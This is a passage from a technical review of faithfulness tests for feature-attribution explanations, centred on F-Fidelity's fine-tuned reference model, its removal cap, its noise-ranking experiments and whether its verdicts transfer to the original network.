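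Scoring by probability instead of accuracy helps a little. Puli and colleagues prove that, if EVAL-X uses the average log-probability of the label, only non-encoding explanations can reach the top score. In the example, showing $c$ together with the coin flip that the label copies ($a$ if $c=1$, $b$ if $c=0$) scores −0.33, while the encoding explanation scores −0.44. But if the explanation may contain only one feature, the encoding explanation scores highest, because always showing $a$ scores −0.61 and always showing $c$ scores −0.69. With accuracy, the encoding explanation ties for the top score even without a size limit. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, likewise constructed two simple encoding schemes for text that get optimal EVAL-X scores.

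REAL-X encodes in this way, although Jethani and colleagues designed it not to. Puli and colleagues made images from four patches, in which the colour of one patch determined which of two animal photographs set the label. When REAL-X had to select one patch, it always selected the animal that set the label and left out the colour patch. Puli and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for the information that the selection itself carries. Estimating the penalty requires training another classifier, which can also make mistakes.

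A test that removes features instead of keeping them can miss the same omission. If $c=1$, removing $a$ leaves the model with $b$ and $c$, which give no information about the label, so accuracy falls to 50%. Removing both $a$ and $c$ also gives 50%, so the test doesn't penalize the explainer for leaving $c$ out.

### F-Fidelity step by step

EVAL-X is an independent model, so it measures whether the selected features predict the label, and says little about whether a particular classifier used them. F-Fidelity stays closer to the classifier. Zheng and colleagues start from the original model's weights and mask much less of each input:

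1. Make a copy $f^r$ of the original model $f$.
2. Fine-tune the copy on the training data, with up to a share $\beta$ of each input masked at random and the true label as the target.
3. For each test input, run the explainer on the original model and take the $s$ highest-scoring features as the explanation.
4. Remove a random part of the explanation, put the result to the copy, and record whether its label is correct. Repeat with $N$ random draws. For Fid-, do the same with features outside the explanation.
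5. Subtract the average over the draws from the copy's result on the intact input, then average over the test set.

The experimenter carries out the first two steps once, and repeats the others for each explainer. If $P_\beta$ is a random mask with ones at the features to remove, the fine-tuning loss is

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{X,Y}\big[\mathcal{L}\big(f^r(X - P_\beta \odot X),\, Y\big)\big],$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual training penalty. The paper describes the mask both as having size $\beta$ and as removing "up to" that share. *Finetune Fidelity (F-Fidelity)*, the project's web page, has "at most". The difference affects how many nearly intact inputs the copy sees in training, since the loss has no separate term for intact ones. This may be why the fine-tuned vision transformer on CIFAR-100 was slightly more accurate with a tenth of the pixels missing than with none missing. When masking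 improves accuracy like this, the scores become negative, which Zheng and colleagues acknowledge can happen.

The score itself is

$$FFid^{+} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{i}\Big[\mathbb{1}\big(y_i = f^r(x_i)\big) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big(y_i = f^r(\chi^{+}_k(x_i))\big)\Big],$$

where $\chi^+_k(x_i)$ is the input after the $k$-th random removal from the explanation. $FFid^-$ has the same form, with removals from outside the explanation. Both terms use the copy, so a difference in accuracy between the two models can't contaminate the score. The fine-tuned CNN for the Boiler data, for instance, is about four points more accurate on intact inputs than the original. Taking the first term from the original would have lowered every explainer's score by those four points.

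How much to remove depends on a share $\alpha$, as in R-Fidelity, but F-Fidelity also limits the total. For an input with $n$ features,

$$\alpha^{+} = \min\Big(\alpha,\ \frac{\beta n}{s}\Big), \qquad \alpha^{-} = \min\Big(\alpha,\ \frac{\beta n}{n-s}\Big).$$

$\alpha^+$ is the share of the explanation to remove, and $\alpha^-$ is the share of the other features to remove. Apart from rounding, the test never removes more than $\beta n$ features, whatever the explanation size. This limit is the largest number of features removed during the copy's fine-tuning. The defaults are $\beta = 0.1$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $N = 50$.

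Zheng and colleagues fine-tune for as many epochs (passes through the training data) as they used to train the original ResNet. On Tiny-ImageNet this took 2,925 seconds, about the same as one ROAR retraining. F-Fidelity saves time by fine-tuning only once. Comparing two explainers took 4,026 seconds with F-Fidelity and 7,378 with ROAR, which also has to run each explainer on the whole training set. F-Fidelity is slower at scoring because it repeats the random draws, taking about 550 seconds per explainer compared with 120 for ROAR, though using ten draws instead of 50 reduces this to about 180.

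### What the cap does to the two scores

For a 32-by-32 image, treated as 1,024 features, with an explanation of 300 pixels, the cap is a tenth of 1,024, or about 102 pixels. Half of the explanation is 150 pixels, which is over the cap, so $\alpha^+$ drops from 0.5 to 0.34. Half of the other 724 pixels is 362, also over the cap, so $\alpha^-$ drops to 0.14.

| Test | Fid+ removes, of 300 | Fid- removes, of 724 |
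|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scores | 300 | 724 |
| R-Fidelity, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 150 | 362 |
| F-Fidelity, defaults | about 102 | about 102 |

With the default settings, the cap limits Fid+ when the explanation covers more than 20% of the input, and Fid- when it covers less than 80%, as explanations nearly always do.

This changes the meaning of Fid-. The ordinary version tests whether the explanation alone is sufficient for the prediction, but F-Fidelity always leaves about 90% of the image in place. A low Fid- now means only that the fine-tuned copy's prediction changes little when F-Fidelity removes a small, random set of pixels outside the explanation.

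Suppose the wolf classifier responds to snow covering 300 pixels, but an unfaithful map marks 300 pixels of the animal instead. Ordinary Fid- deletes everything outside the map, including all the snow, so it should show that the map is wrong, provided the reference model can handle so much missing input. F-Fidelity's version removes only about 102 of the 724 pixels outside the map, and about 42 of those are snow. The other 258 snow pixels remain, so the fine-tuned copy still outputs "wolf" and the wrong map gets a perfect Fid- of zero.

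Fid+ has to expose this map, but it might fail too. Removing 102 animal pixels changes nothing, so the wrong map correctly gets a Fid+ of zero. But for a correct map of the snow, Fid+ removes only 102 of the 300 snow pixels. If the remaining 198 are still enough for "wolf", the correct map also gets zero and the two maps tie. Whether this happens depends on how much redundancy the copy can exploit, and fine-tuning on scattered holes trains it to exploit redundancy.

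Raising $\beta$ would restore a test of sufficiency. To show the copy a 300-pixel explanation alone, the experimenter would have to fine-tune it with 71% of the pixels missing and set $\alpha$ to 1. EVAL-X and the Counterfactual Training of Hase and colleagues both move toward heavier masking. But adapting to such heavy masking may take the copy further from the original model, which is a reason for the low default.

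### Why the copy doesn't learn from the explainer's masks

In the left-or-right example of information leakage, ROAR's new model learned the class from the position of the hole. F-Fidelity's fine-tuning scatters holes over both halves in both classes. The mask $M$ is therefore independent of the class $Y$, so $I(M;Y) = 0$ and the model can't learn the class from the mask. At test time, the explainer's masks differ between the classes, but the fine-tuned copy hasn't been trained to connect a hole on the left with the label "left".

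The same reasoning covers explainers that hide the label in their choice of features, as L2X did.

However, fine-tuning on random masks may not remove all the associations a network already had. A network that outputs "crossword puzzle" for scattered black squares already associates the shape of the holes with a class, and the fine-tuned copy inherits that association. Fine-tuning corrects it for the kinds of mask used in training, but some of it may remain for other kinds.

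### Are the test inputs really familiar to the copy?

Zheng and colleagues write in their abstract that the random masking "ensures" that removal doesn't create an out-of-distribution input. The cap does keep the *number* of missing features within the range the copy trained on, but it doesn't control where they are. Fine-tuning removes features from anywhere in the input, while the Fid+ test removes them only from the explanation.

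In the example with 1,024 pixels, a fine-tuning mask that removes 102 pixels takes about 30 of them, give or take four, from the region covered by the explanation. The Fid+ mask takes all 102 from that region, which leaves it missing 34% of its pixels, while the copy was fine-tuned with about 10% missing there. The difference is larger for smaller explanations. Any explanation that covers up to 20% of the input loses half its pixels, since the cap doesn't apply to it. The Fid- masks are closer to the fine-tuning masks, with 14% of the pixels missing outside the explanation and none inside it.

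The copy will never have been fine-tuned on a mask that falls entirely inside a given region of 300 pixels. If fine-tuning always removes exactly 102 pixels, every set of 102 is equally likely, so every test mask is technically possible. But the chance that a random mask falls entirely inside that region is less than one in $10^{60}$.

How much harm this does is an open question, and probably depends on the explainer. Gradient maps tend to mark pixels scattered across the image, so a random part of such a map looks much like a fine-tuning mask. GradCAM tends to mark one compact region, so its test images have a single badly damaged patch. Such a patch is less like the masks used in fine-tuning, and harder to fill in from neighbouring pixels. Both effects lower accuracy and so raise Fid+, whether or not the original model used the region. Smooth maps would then have an advantage, as they do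 under ROAR and ROAD, but a smaller one because at least half of the patch always remains.

We can't answer this question from the accuracy figures for the fine-tuned copies, because Zheng and colleagues measured them with uniformly random masks. A more informative control would be to choose compact regions at random, without using the model, and thin them out in the same way as in the test. If the copy is less accurate with these masks than when the same number of pixels is missing from random places, the difference is an advantage that any compact map has, whether or not it is faithful. Including random patches of different sizes in the fine-tuning masks might be a simple remedy. Zheng and colleagues allow for patches in their description of the mask generator, and random patches are as independent of the class as random pixels.

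The concern is smaller for short texts, where removals have less room to cluster. For example, removing a tenth of a 20-word sentence takes out only two words.

### Reading the explanation size from the curve

Zheng and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, an experimenter can use $FFid^+$ to find how many features matter, which would make the choice of explanation size less arbitrary. The experimenter computes the score for many sizes $s$ and looks for the size at which it stops rising or starts to fall.

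The theorem assumes that the features of every input fall into *influence tiers* of fixed sizes, with $c_1$ features in the top tier. The probability of the correct label depends only on how many features of each tier are left, and one more feature in a higher tier outweighs any number in lower ones. The explainer ranks features by their Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over all the combinations of other features it could join. Under these conditions it ranks the tiers correctly. Finally, the copy must handle up to $\beta n$ removals perfectly, so that its accuracy on a masked input reflects only the information that remains. The theorem then states that the expected $FFid^+$ increases for $s \le c_1$ and decreases for

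$$s \ge \max\Big(c_1,\ \frac{\beta n}{\alpha}\Big).$$

Suppose an input has 1,000 features, of which 150 are equally important and the rest are irrelevant, and the score is proportional to the number of important features lost. By default, the test removes half of the explanation, up to 100 features.

| Explanation size $s$ | Features removed | Important ones among them, on average |
|---|---|---|
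| 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 150 | 75 | 75 |
| 200 | 100 | 75 |
| 300 | 100 | 50 |
| 600 | 100 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 15 |

Up to size 150, the explanation contains only important features, so the test removes more of them as the explanation grows. Between 150 and 200, the test removes more features but a smaller share of them is important, and these effects cancel exactly, so the score stays flat. Beyond 200, the number removed stays at 100 while the share of important features keeps shrinking, so the score falls. Only the cap causes this fall. With R-Fidelity, which always removes half, the average would stay at 75 up to size 1,000.

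One end of the flat stretch is at $\beta n/\alpha$, which is 200 here and known in advance, and the other is at the true size. If 300 features were important instead of 150, the curve would rise to 200, stay flat to 300 and then fall. An experimenter who isn't sure which end is which can change $\beta$ in the scoring step and see which one moves.

The published proof seems to contain a slip. For sizes below $c_1$, the test removes only top-tier features, but the proof treats all the lower tiers as masked. Correcting the numbers doesn't change the conclusion.

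The assumptions are more of a limitation. A prediction often depends on which features are left as well as how many, for example when two neighbouring pixels are interchangeable but two distant ones are not. Redundancy can also flatten the whole curve. If any 60 of the 150 important features are enough for the correct label, removing at most 75 of them never changes the prediction, and the score is zero at every size. The proof also relies on the assumption of a perfect copy, but the fine-tuned Boiler CNN still lost 22 points of accuracy when a tenth of its input was missing.

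The theorem also requires an explainer that ranks the features correctly. Someone using F-Fidelity to find out which explainer is accurate hasn't yet identified one. A poor explainer's curve may also bend, and its shape doesn't show whether the ranking was right.

Zheng and colleagues checked the prediction on coloured MNIST, a dataset of coloured handwritten digits. They rescaled and cropped the images so that the digit covered 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the area, and treated the digit's pixels as the top tier. They trained a small convolutional network and computed the curves for three values of $\alpha$ and five of $\beta$. With the default values, the flat stretch should run from 10% to 20% for the smallest digits and from 20% to 25% for the largest. They report that one can identify the digit's size from the flat stretch, though the transitions were gradual rather than sharp. They attribute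 the gradual transitions to some of the digit's pixels being more important than others.

This is a favourable case for the method because there are only two tiers and people can see the boundary between them. The standard version of the dataset also has a black background, and Zheng and colleagues remove pixels by setting them to zero, which is black. If they kept that background, removing a background pixel left the image unchanged. The lower tier would then have had no influence by construction, and removals there could not have made an input unfamiliar. In a photograph, blacking out an irrelevant patch of sky does change the image, and the curve would include any effect that the blacked-out patch still has on the copy's output.

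## Does the fine-tuned model rank explanations better than the original model?

To compare two tests of faithfulness, researchers need explanations whose correct ranking they already know. Nobody knows whether GradCAM or Integrated Gradients is more faithful to a given network, so Zheng and colleagues compared the tests on increasingly noisy versions of one explainer's maps, where less noise should mean a better map.

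### Ranking maps by their noise

The experiment on images has four steps:

1. Run one explainer on the test images.
2. Make six versions of every map, with noise shares of 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. The last version is entirely random.
3. Score each version at 19 explanation sizes, from 5% to 95% of the input.
4. Rank the six versions by score and compare this ranking with the amount of noise.

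The comparison uses Spearman's rank correlation. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of version $i$, and there are $n$ versions, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

which for six versions comes to $1 - \sum_i d_i^2/35$.

A good map has a high Fid+, so Fid+ should fall as the noise rises, and a perfect result is −1. Fid- should rise with the noise, so a perfect result is +1. Zheng and colleagues label the Fid+ results MoRF and the Fid- results LeRF.

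Suppose Fid+ puts the noise-free map fourth instead of first and also swaps the two noisiest maps. The noise-free map is three places off and the other five are one place off each, so the squared differences add up to 9 + 5 = 14. The agreement with the correct order is 1 − 14/35 = 0.60, which appears in the results as −0.60. A random ordering of six maps would do at least this well about 12% of the time and would reach −1.00 once in 720 times.

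Zheng and colleagues compute two correlations across the 19 sizes. For the *macro* correlation, they rank the six versions by the area under each one's curve across all sizes. For the *micro* correlation, they rank the versions separately at each size and average the 19 correlations. The table gives the macro correlations for MoRF on images.

| Data, network and explainer | Original model | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
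|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet, GradCAM | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet, LayerCAM | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.26 | −0.26 |
| CIFAR-100, ViT, SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.94 | −0.94 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet, GradCAM | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
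| Tiny-ImageNet, ViT, SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.82 | −0.83 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

F-Fidelity has the best result in every row, though it often ties with R-Fidelity. It is also the only test with the right sign for GradCAM and LayerCAM on CIFAR-100.

Those two results are still poor. A random ordering would match or beat −0.26 about a third of the time, so the LayerCAM result is weak evidence that F-Fidelity can rank these maps. F-Fidelity's micro correlation on LayerCAM is −0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.61. With a spread that wide, some of the averaged correlations must have been positive, meaning that noisier maps scored better. Zheng and colleagues nevertheless describe the LayerCAM results as consistent with F-Fidelity's "superior performance", which is true only compared with the other three tests.

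The macro figures can also make a test look better than it is, because a few explanation sizes with large differences between the maps can dominate the area. With GradCAM on Tiny-ImageNet, the original model has a macro correlation of −0.97 but a micro correlation of −0.42, while F-Fidelity has −1.00 on both. The micro figures, where the original model usually does worse, are therefore more relevant to anyone who tests at a single explanation size.

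ROAR's 0.99 for GradCAM means it ranked the maps almost exactly backwards. Its bias toward smooth masks can't explain this, since noise makes masks less smooth and should have lowered their scores. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the cause is information leakage and perhaps incomplete retraining. Leakage fits the pattern because a clean GradCAM mask may follow the object's outline and so reveal its class, which a random mask can't do.

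All four tests have a macro LeRF correlation of 1.00 in every row of the table, so the only evidence for a fine-tuned reference on images comes from Fid+.

### Sensor readings and text

On the Boiler data, the tests differ in Fid- instead. With an LSTM, all four have MoRF correlations between −0.98 and −1.00, but their LeRF correlations are 0.22 for the original model, 0.36 for ROAR, 0.53 for R-Fidelity and 0.86 for F-Fidelity. The dataset has only 400 samples. At some explanation sizes, the original model and ROAR gave different versions the same score, so Zheng and colleagues couldn't compute a micro correlation for them.

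The comparison also used PAM, a dataset of body-worn sensor readings from eight kinds of activity. With an LSTM, every test ranked the maps perfectly on the macro measure. With a convolutional network, the original model's MoRF correlation was 0.78, while R-Fidelity and F-Fidelity both reached −1.00.

On text, the original model ranks explanations about as well as its fine-tuned copy. For an LSTM on SST2, the original model, R-Fidelity and F-Fidelity all have perfect macro correlations, and F-Fidelity's micro correlation for MoRF is slightly worse, at −0.99 against −1.00. The three tests also tie on BoolQ, a yes-or-no question set. (The published tables give the original model +1.00 for MoRF on BoolQ, but this must be a sign error, since the same tables show a correlation of −1.00 between its MoRF and LeRF rankings.) The largest difference on text is for a Transformer on SST2, where the original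 model's macro correlation is −0.94, equivalent to swapping one neighbouring pair of maps. Zheng and colleagues didn't run ROAR on text.

The F-Fidelity paper recommends its method when random masking sharply lowers the original model's accuracy. But the size of that drop doesn't predict very well how accurately the model ranks explanations. On the Boiler data, masking lowers the CNN's accuracy more than the LSTM's, yet the original CNN's LeRF correlation is 0.91, far better than the LSTM's 0.22. A model can lose a lot of accuracy and still rank explanations correctly if it loses about the same amount for each of them.

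### How much of the gain comes from fine-tuning?

Unlike the ordinary test, F-Fidelity fine-tunes the reference model and removes a random part of the explanation instead of all of it. R-Fidelity makes only the second change, so comparing the two gives some idea of what fine-tuning adds.

In most cases, the macro correlations cannot show any benefit from fine-tuning. R-Fidelity already ranks the maps perfectly, for both MoRF and LeRF, in 12 of the 15 combinations of data, network and explainer that Zheng and colleagues report. F-Fidelity improves on it only in the other three, which are GradCAM and LayerCAM on CIFAR-100 and the LSTM on Boiler. The results for GradCAM on CIFAR-100 are as follows.

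| Reference model | Whole explanation removed | Random part removed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.81 | 0.20 |
| Fine-tuned copy | not reported | −0.60 |

Removing only a random part improves the correlation by 0.61, and switching to the fine-tuned copy improves it by another 0.80. But F-Fidelity, unlike R-Fidelity, also caps the total amount removed, so some of the 0.80 may come from the cap. Running F-Fidelity's capped removals on the original model would separate the effect of the cap from that of fine-tuning.

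Zheng and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that leaves out part of a method to see what it contributes. They left out partial removal, giving the fine-tuned copy inputs with the whole explanation removed. In their plot, the copy's correlations fall between those of the original model and those of full F-Fidelity, so fine-tuning helps even without partial removal. This held even though the copy was trained with at most a tenth of each input missing, while the test removed up to 95%.

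However, they ran this ablation only for SmoothGrad-Squared on CIFAR-100, where R-Fidelity gets a perfect macro correlation without fine-tuning. The ablation therefore shows that fine-tuning helps when the test removes whole explanations, but not that F-Fidelity needs it. The same ablation for GradCAM would fill the empty cell in the table and be much more informative.

Fine-tuning is also the slowest step. It takes nearly three-quarters of F-Fidelity's time in the two-explainer comparison on Tiny-ImageNet, and R-Fidelity skips it. F-Fidelity took 4,026 seconds in that comparison and ROAR took 7,378, but the gap depends on the number of explainers. With one explainer, the two methods take about equally long, at roughly 3,470 and 3,670 seconds. With ten, at the same rates, F-Fidelity would take about 8,400 seconds and ROAR about 36,900. The ROAR figures include only one retraining per explainer,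 whereas Hooker and colleagues trained five models at every removal level, so the full procedure would take far longer.

### Noise also changes the shape of the mask

The six versions of a map differ in shape as well as faithfulness. A clean GradCAM map marks one compact region, but as the noise increases, the marked pixels spread over the whole image. A test could therefore rank the versions in the expected order by measuring only the shape of the mask.

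The direction of this effect depends on the reference model. Scattered holes disturb the original ResNet most, which gives noisy maps better Fid+ scores. Compact holes may disturb the fine-tuned copy more, which would give clean maps better scores. Some of the improvement from 0.20 to −0.60 may come from this reversal rather than from a better measurement of faithfulness.

The shape of the kept regions could also explain the perfect LeRF results. When ordinary Fid- keeps only the explanation, a clean map leaves an intact patch of the image, while a random map leaves isolated pixels. A network may recognize an ear or a wheel in a patch from almost anywhere on the object, but it can recognize little from isolated pixels. Fid- would then rise with the noise in the map whether or not the clean map was faithful, which may be why even the original model scored 1.00.

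Two control experiments would help, and Zheng and colleagues report neither. In the first, the starting map would be a compact region chosen at random. None of its six versions would contain information about the model, so a sound test should rank them in no consistent order. A correlation near −1 would show that shape was affecting the test's results.

The second control would degrade the explanations without changing their shapes. The experimenter would give a growing share of the images, from 0% to 100%, another image's map instead of adding noise. The masks would stay just as compact, and only the match between map and image would get worse.

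The noise design also assumes that the clean map is better than a random one. Independent noise can't add information about the model, so adding more of it shouldn't make a good map more faithful. But if GradCAM's maps of the CIFAR-100 network are hardly better than random, there is almost no correct order for any test to recover. F-Fidelity's −0.60 might then reflect a poor explainer rather than a poor test, and the experiment can't distinguish the two.

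### Ranking different explainers

People use faithfulness tests mainly to choose between explainers, which is harder than ranking copies of one map with different amounts of added noise. The copies all come from the same method, and their noise levels are far apart. Two real explainers can differ only slightly in faithfulness but greatly in resolution, smoothness and how they treat negative scores.

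Zheng and colleagues made one comparison of this kind, between GradCAM and plain gradient maps. The table gives the F-Fidelity scores, averaged over explanation sizes.

| Data | Fid+, GradCAM | Fid+, gradient | Fid-, GradCAM | Fid-, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.229 | 0.202 | 0.055 | 0.105 |
| ImageNet | 0.112 | 0.067 | 0.005 | 0.009 |

GradCAM scores better than gradient maps on both metrics and both datasets. Zheng and colleagues consider this ranking correct because GradCAM's maps are more focused and gradient maps are noisier. But that describes how the maps look, so it supports their plausibility, not their faithfulness. Their masks also differ in shape in a way that would favour GradCAM on Fid+.

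Another weakness of the ImageNet comparison is that Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on 5,000 images and then scored the explainers on 500 of the same images. They did this to allow a controlled comparison, and they warn that the fine-tuned copy is suitable only for comparing explainers on that set. But a network can memorize its training images. If the copy can identify a photograph from an irrelevant corner of the background, removing the features the original model used will barely affect its prediction. The Fid- scores close to zero are consistent with memorization, although F-Fidelity's cap on removals also keeps Fid- low. Fine-tuning on one set of images and scoring on another, as in the Tiny-ImageNet experiment, avoids this problem.

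Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, check their tests against a ranking of real explainers that they derive from theory. They expect Integrated Gradients to beat SmoothGrad because it compares each feature with an explicit baseline for "missing", and SmoothGrad to beat plain gradients because it averages out noise. In their main test, *Keep and Fine-tune*, they keep the features that an explainer ranks highest, remove the rest, and fine-tune the explained model on what remains. They rate an explainer as better if the model is more accurate after fine-tuning. In the version that takes the least compute, they fine-tune only the final classification layer, on a tenth of the training data.

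On three small image datasets, every version of this test ranked Integrated Gradients first. ROAR's rankings varied, with Integrated Gradients first on one dataset and last on another. Unlike the noise experiments, these results provide evidence about real explainers, but the theoretical order is a weaker standard than it seems. The test fills removed pixels with the same baseline value that Integrated Gradients uses, which may favor that explainer. Fine-tuning on each explainer's own masks also lets the mask's shape reveal the class, and in a test that keeps the top features, this leak improves the explainer's score.

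The theory also failed to predict one of the larger experiments. On ImageNet with a Swin transformer, Integrated Gradients did no better than random. Cai and colleagues attribute this to the explainer, suggesting that its gradients were nearly flat along most of the path from the baseline or that interacting features cancelled out. Either could be true, but if every disagreement with the theory is blamed on the explainer, no result can count against the test. Cai and colleagues don't evaluate F-Fidelity.

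### Do the rankings hold for other images and other models?

A ranking averaged over thousands of images can be stable even if the test is nearly useless for any one of them. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that psychologists use to check whether different raters agree. They treated each image as a rater that ranks the explainers:

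$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the images' rankings, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means the ranking is the same for every image, and 0 means the rankings agree no more than random ones would. Researchers often consider the rankings unreliable when alpha is below 0.65.

Tomsett and colleagues tested four explainers and an edge detector on all 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, using the original model as the reference. The highest alpha was 0.48, for MoRF with removed pixels set to the dataset's average colour. It fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, which ranked low on most images. With random colours instead of the average, alpha was 0.22 with the edge detector and 0.13 without it.

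Low agreement between images can reflect a real difference, because one explainer may be better on some images and worse on others. Either way, an explainer's average score is a poor guide to whether its map of a particular image is faithful. The same caution applies to F-Fidelity, because its correlations come from scores averaged over a test set, and Zheng and colleagues don't report how well the rankings agree across individual images.

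The two removal orders also gave opposite rankings. Under LeRF, the edge detector was among the best explainers, although it does not use the model. It gives low scores to flat areas of colour, and replacing those areas with an average colour removes little that helps to identify the object. An edge detector would therefore be useful in the F-Fidelity experiments, particularly for Fid-, which also removes low-ranked pixels and sets them to a single colour.

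Training on masked images seems to make rankings more consistent between images, on average. In *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification*, Gomez and Mouchère (2023) trained ResNet-50 networks on both ordinary and masked images, then ranked 12 explainers with eight faithfulness scores on five datasets. Consistency, measured by alpha, rose by an average of 0.06. Adding a training loss that discourages overconfidence increased the gain to 0.07.

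Results varied widely around these averages. On photographs of cars, the combined training raised alpha from 0.07 to 0.36 for a score computed by masking the highlighted regions, but lowered it from 0.61 to 0.50 for a score computed by masking everything else. For the four gradient-based explainers, the average gain was close to zero. Gomez and Mouchère also chose their masks using a rough attribution map rather than at random, and they explained the newly trained networks instead of the originals. Their results make it plausible that fine-tuning on random masks would improve consistency, but they didn't test this directly.

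Rankings also change from one model to another. In *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2024) ranked eight explainers on combinations of six convolutional networks and four image datasets, using the original models as references. They call a correlation between two rankings strong if it is above 0.8. Only 2 of 18 correlations were strong when they changed the network and kept the dataset, and 5 of 18 were strong when they changed the dataset and kept the network. The MoRF and LeRF rankings did not correlate strongly in any of the nine cases they compared. They also tried ROAD's linear fill instead of ordinary removal on four cases, and none of the correlations among those cases was strong.

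However, the rankings hardly changed during a single training run. For a ResNet-18 trained on satellite images, they were almost identical after 100, 150 and 200 passes through the data. The disagreement between networks is therefore unlikely to be random measurement error. Different explainers may suit different networks, or each network may respond to masked pixels in its own consistent way. A fine-tuned reference should reduce the second effect, so repeating the study with F-Fidelity would help to distinguish the two. If the rankings still varied as much between networks, it would be more likely that different explainers suit different networks.

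The published evidence for F-Fidelity's rankings comes from Zheng and colleagues, and no one seems to have replicated it independently. Other researchers are proposing different remedies. *Faithfulness Under the Distribution* (Zhu et al., 2026) fills the masked regions with a diffusion model and reports judgments that differ significantly from those of earlier tests. Each group considers its own judgments more reliable. A direct comparison would have to use the same explainers and networks, and include maps with realistic shapes that contain no information about the model.

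## Does the fine-tuned model's verdict apply to the original model?

In F-Fidelity, the explainer analyses the original model, but every output that enters the score comes from the fine-tuned copy. A high Fid+ therefore shows that the copy's output depends on the features the explainer found in the original. This result applies to the original only if both models use the same features. Hase and colleagues object that retraining evaluates a model with different training, and their objection applies here too. Fine-tuning starts from the original's weights, so the two models are more likely to use the same features than under ROAR, but it also deliberately changes how the model responds to missing features.

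### How far apart are the two models?

Fine-tuning changed accuracy on intact inputs by less than a quarter of a percentage point for three of the six networks that Zheng and colleagues tested. The vision transformer on CIFAR-100 fell from 50.25% to 46.91%, the Boiler LSTM fell by about three points, and the Boiler CNN rose from 82.22% to 86.39%. The original Boiler CNN and its fine-tuned copy must therefore label at least 4% of the intact test inputs differently.

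Nearly equal accuracy is weak evidence that two models make the same predictions. The CIFAR-100 ResNet is right on 73.23% of images and its copy on 73.10%. With these accuracies, the two could agree on anywhere from 46.33% to 99.87% of images.

Zheng and colleagues therefore also compared the ResNet's predictions directly with those of copies fine-tuned at several values of $\beta$, the maximum share of the input masked during fine-tuning. They describe the agreement on intact images as high. When they masked 5% to 50% of the pixels, copies with a higher $\beta$ were more accurate but agreed less with the original.

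Fine-tuning is meant to cause some of that disagreement. With a tenth of the pixels missing, the copy's accuracy is 31 points higher than the original's, so the two must disagree on at least 31% of images. Agreement with the original therefore can't validate the copy on the masked images that the test uses, because a changed label could mean either that the copy has stopped reacting to the missing pixels or that it has started using different features.

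Zheng and colleagues reply that light masking, applied in the same way to every class, preserves the model's *global* decision boundary, the overall division of inputs into classes. They compare this masking to dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and often helps it generalize. They say fine-tuning mainly smooths the *local* boundary, which they define as the model's response to small changes to individual inputs. They recommend a moderate $\beta$, such as 0.1, as a compromise.

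This is a reasonable account of why accuracy changes so little. But on the same account, fine-tuning changes the model's local response, which matters more here because explanations of single predictions and removal tests are both about that response.

The evidence that fine-tuning preserves explanations is a visual comparison. Zheng and colleagues ran GradCAM on the original and fine-tuned networks for some Tiny-ImageNet photographs and found that the maps highlighted similar regions, with small differences in intensity. But GradCAM maps are coarse, and two unrelated networks might both highlight the main object. A more informative test would correlate the two models' maps over the whole test set, for several explainers, and compare the result with the correlation between two networks trained from different random starts. If the fine-tuned and original models' maps were no more alike than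 those of the separately trained networks, there would be little reason to apply the fine-tuned model's verdict to the original.

### When two features carry the same information

A copy can agree with the original on every intact input and still give the wrong verdict. For example, suppose a model is given readings from two sensors, A and B, to detect faulty machines. Both sensors always read 1 for a faulty machine and 0 for a working one, and half the machines are faulty. The original model uses only sensor A.

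Fine-tuning masks A in some training examples and B in others. When A is missing, the copy can reduce its errors only by using B, so it learns to use whichever sensor remains. The table shows the accuracy lost, in points, when the test removes one sensor.

| Sensor removed | Original model | Fine-tuned copy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 |

An explanation that marks A is correct, and one that marks B is wrong. Their Fid+ scores differ by 50 points on the original model, but both are zero on the copy. Fid- on the copy doesn't distinguish them either, because the copy is perfectly accurate when it sees only A or only B.

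Lighter masking doesn't necessarily avoid this. Consider a linear model that predicts the shared reading as $w_A A + w_B B$, and suppose that training sets each sensor to zero independently with probability $p$. The expected squared error is proportional to

$$\big(1-(1-p)(w_A+w_B)\big)^2 + p(1-p)\big(w_A^2+w_B^2\big).$$

Without masking, $p$ is zero and any two weights that add up to 1 are perfect, including the original's weights of 1 and 0. With any masking, the second term makes equal weights of $1/(2-p)$ the best choice. For $p = 0.1$, that is about 0.53 for both sensors. A smaller $p$ weakens the preference for equal weights, but the best solution still uses both sensors equally. A deep network may stop well short of that solution, but Zheng and colleagues fine-tune for as many epochs as the original training took, which gives the weights plenty of time to change.

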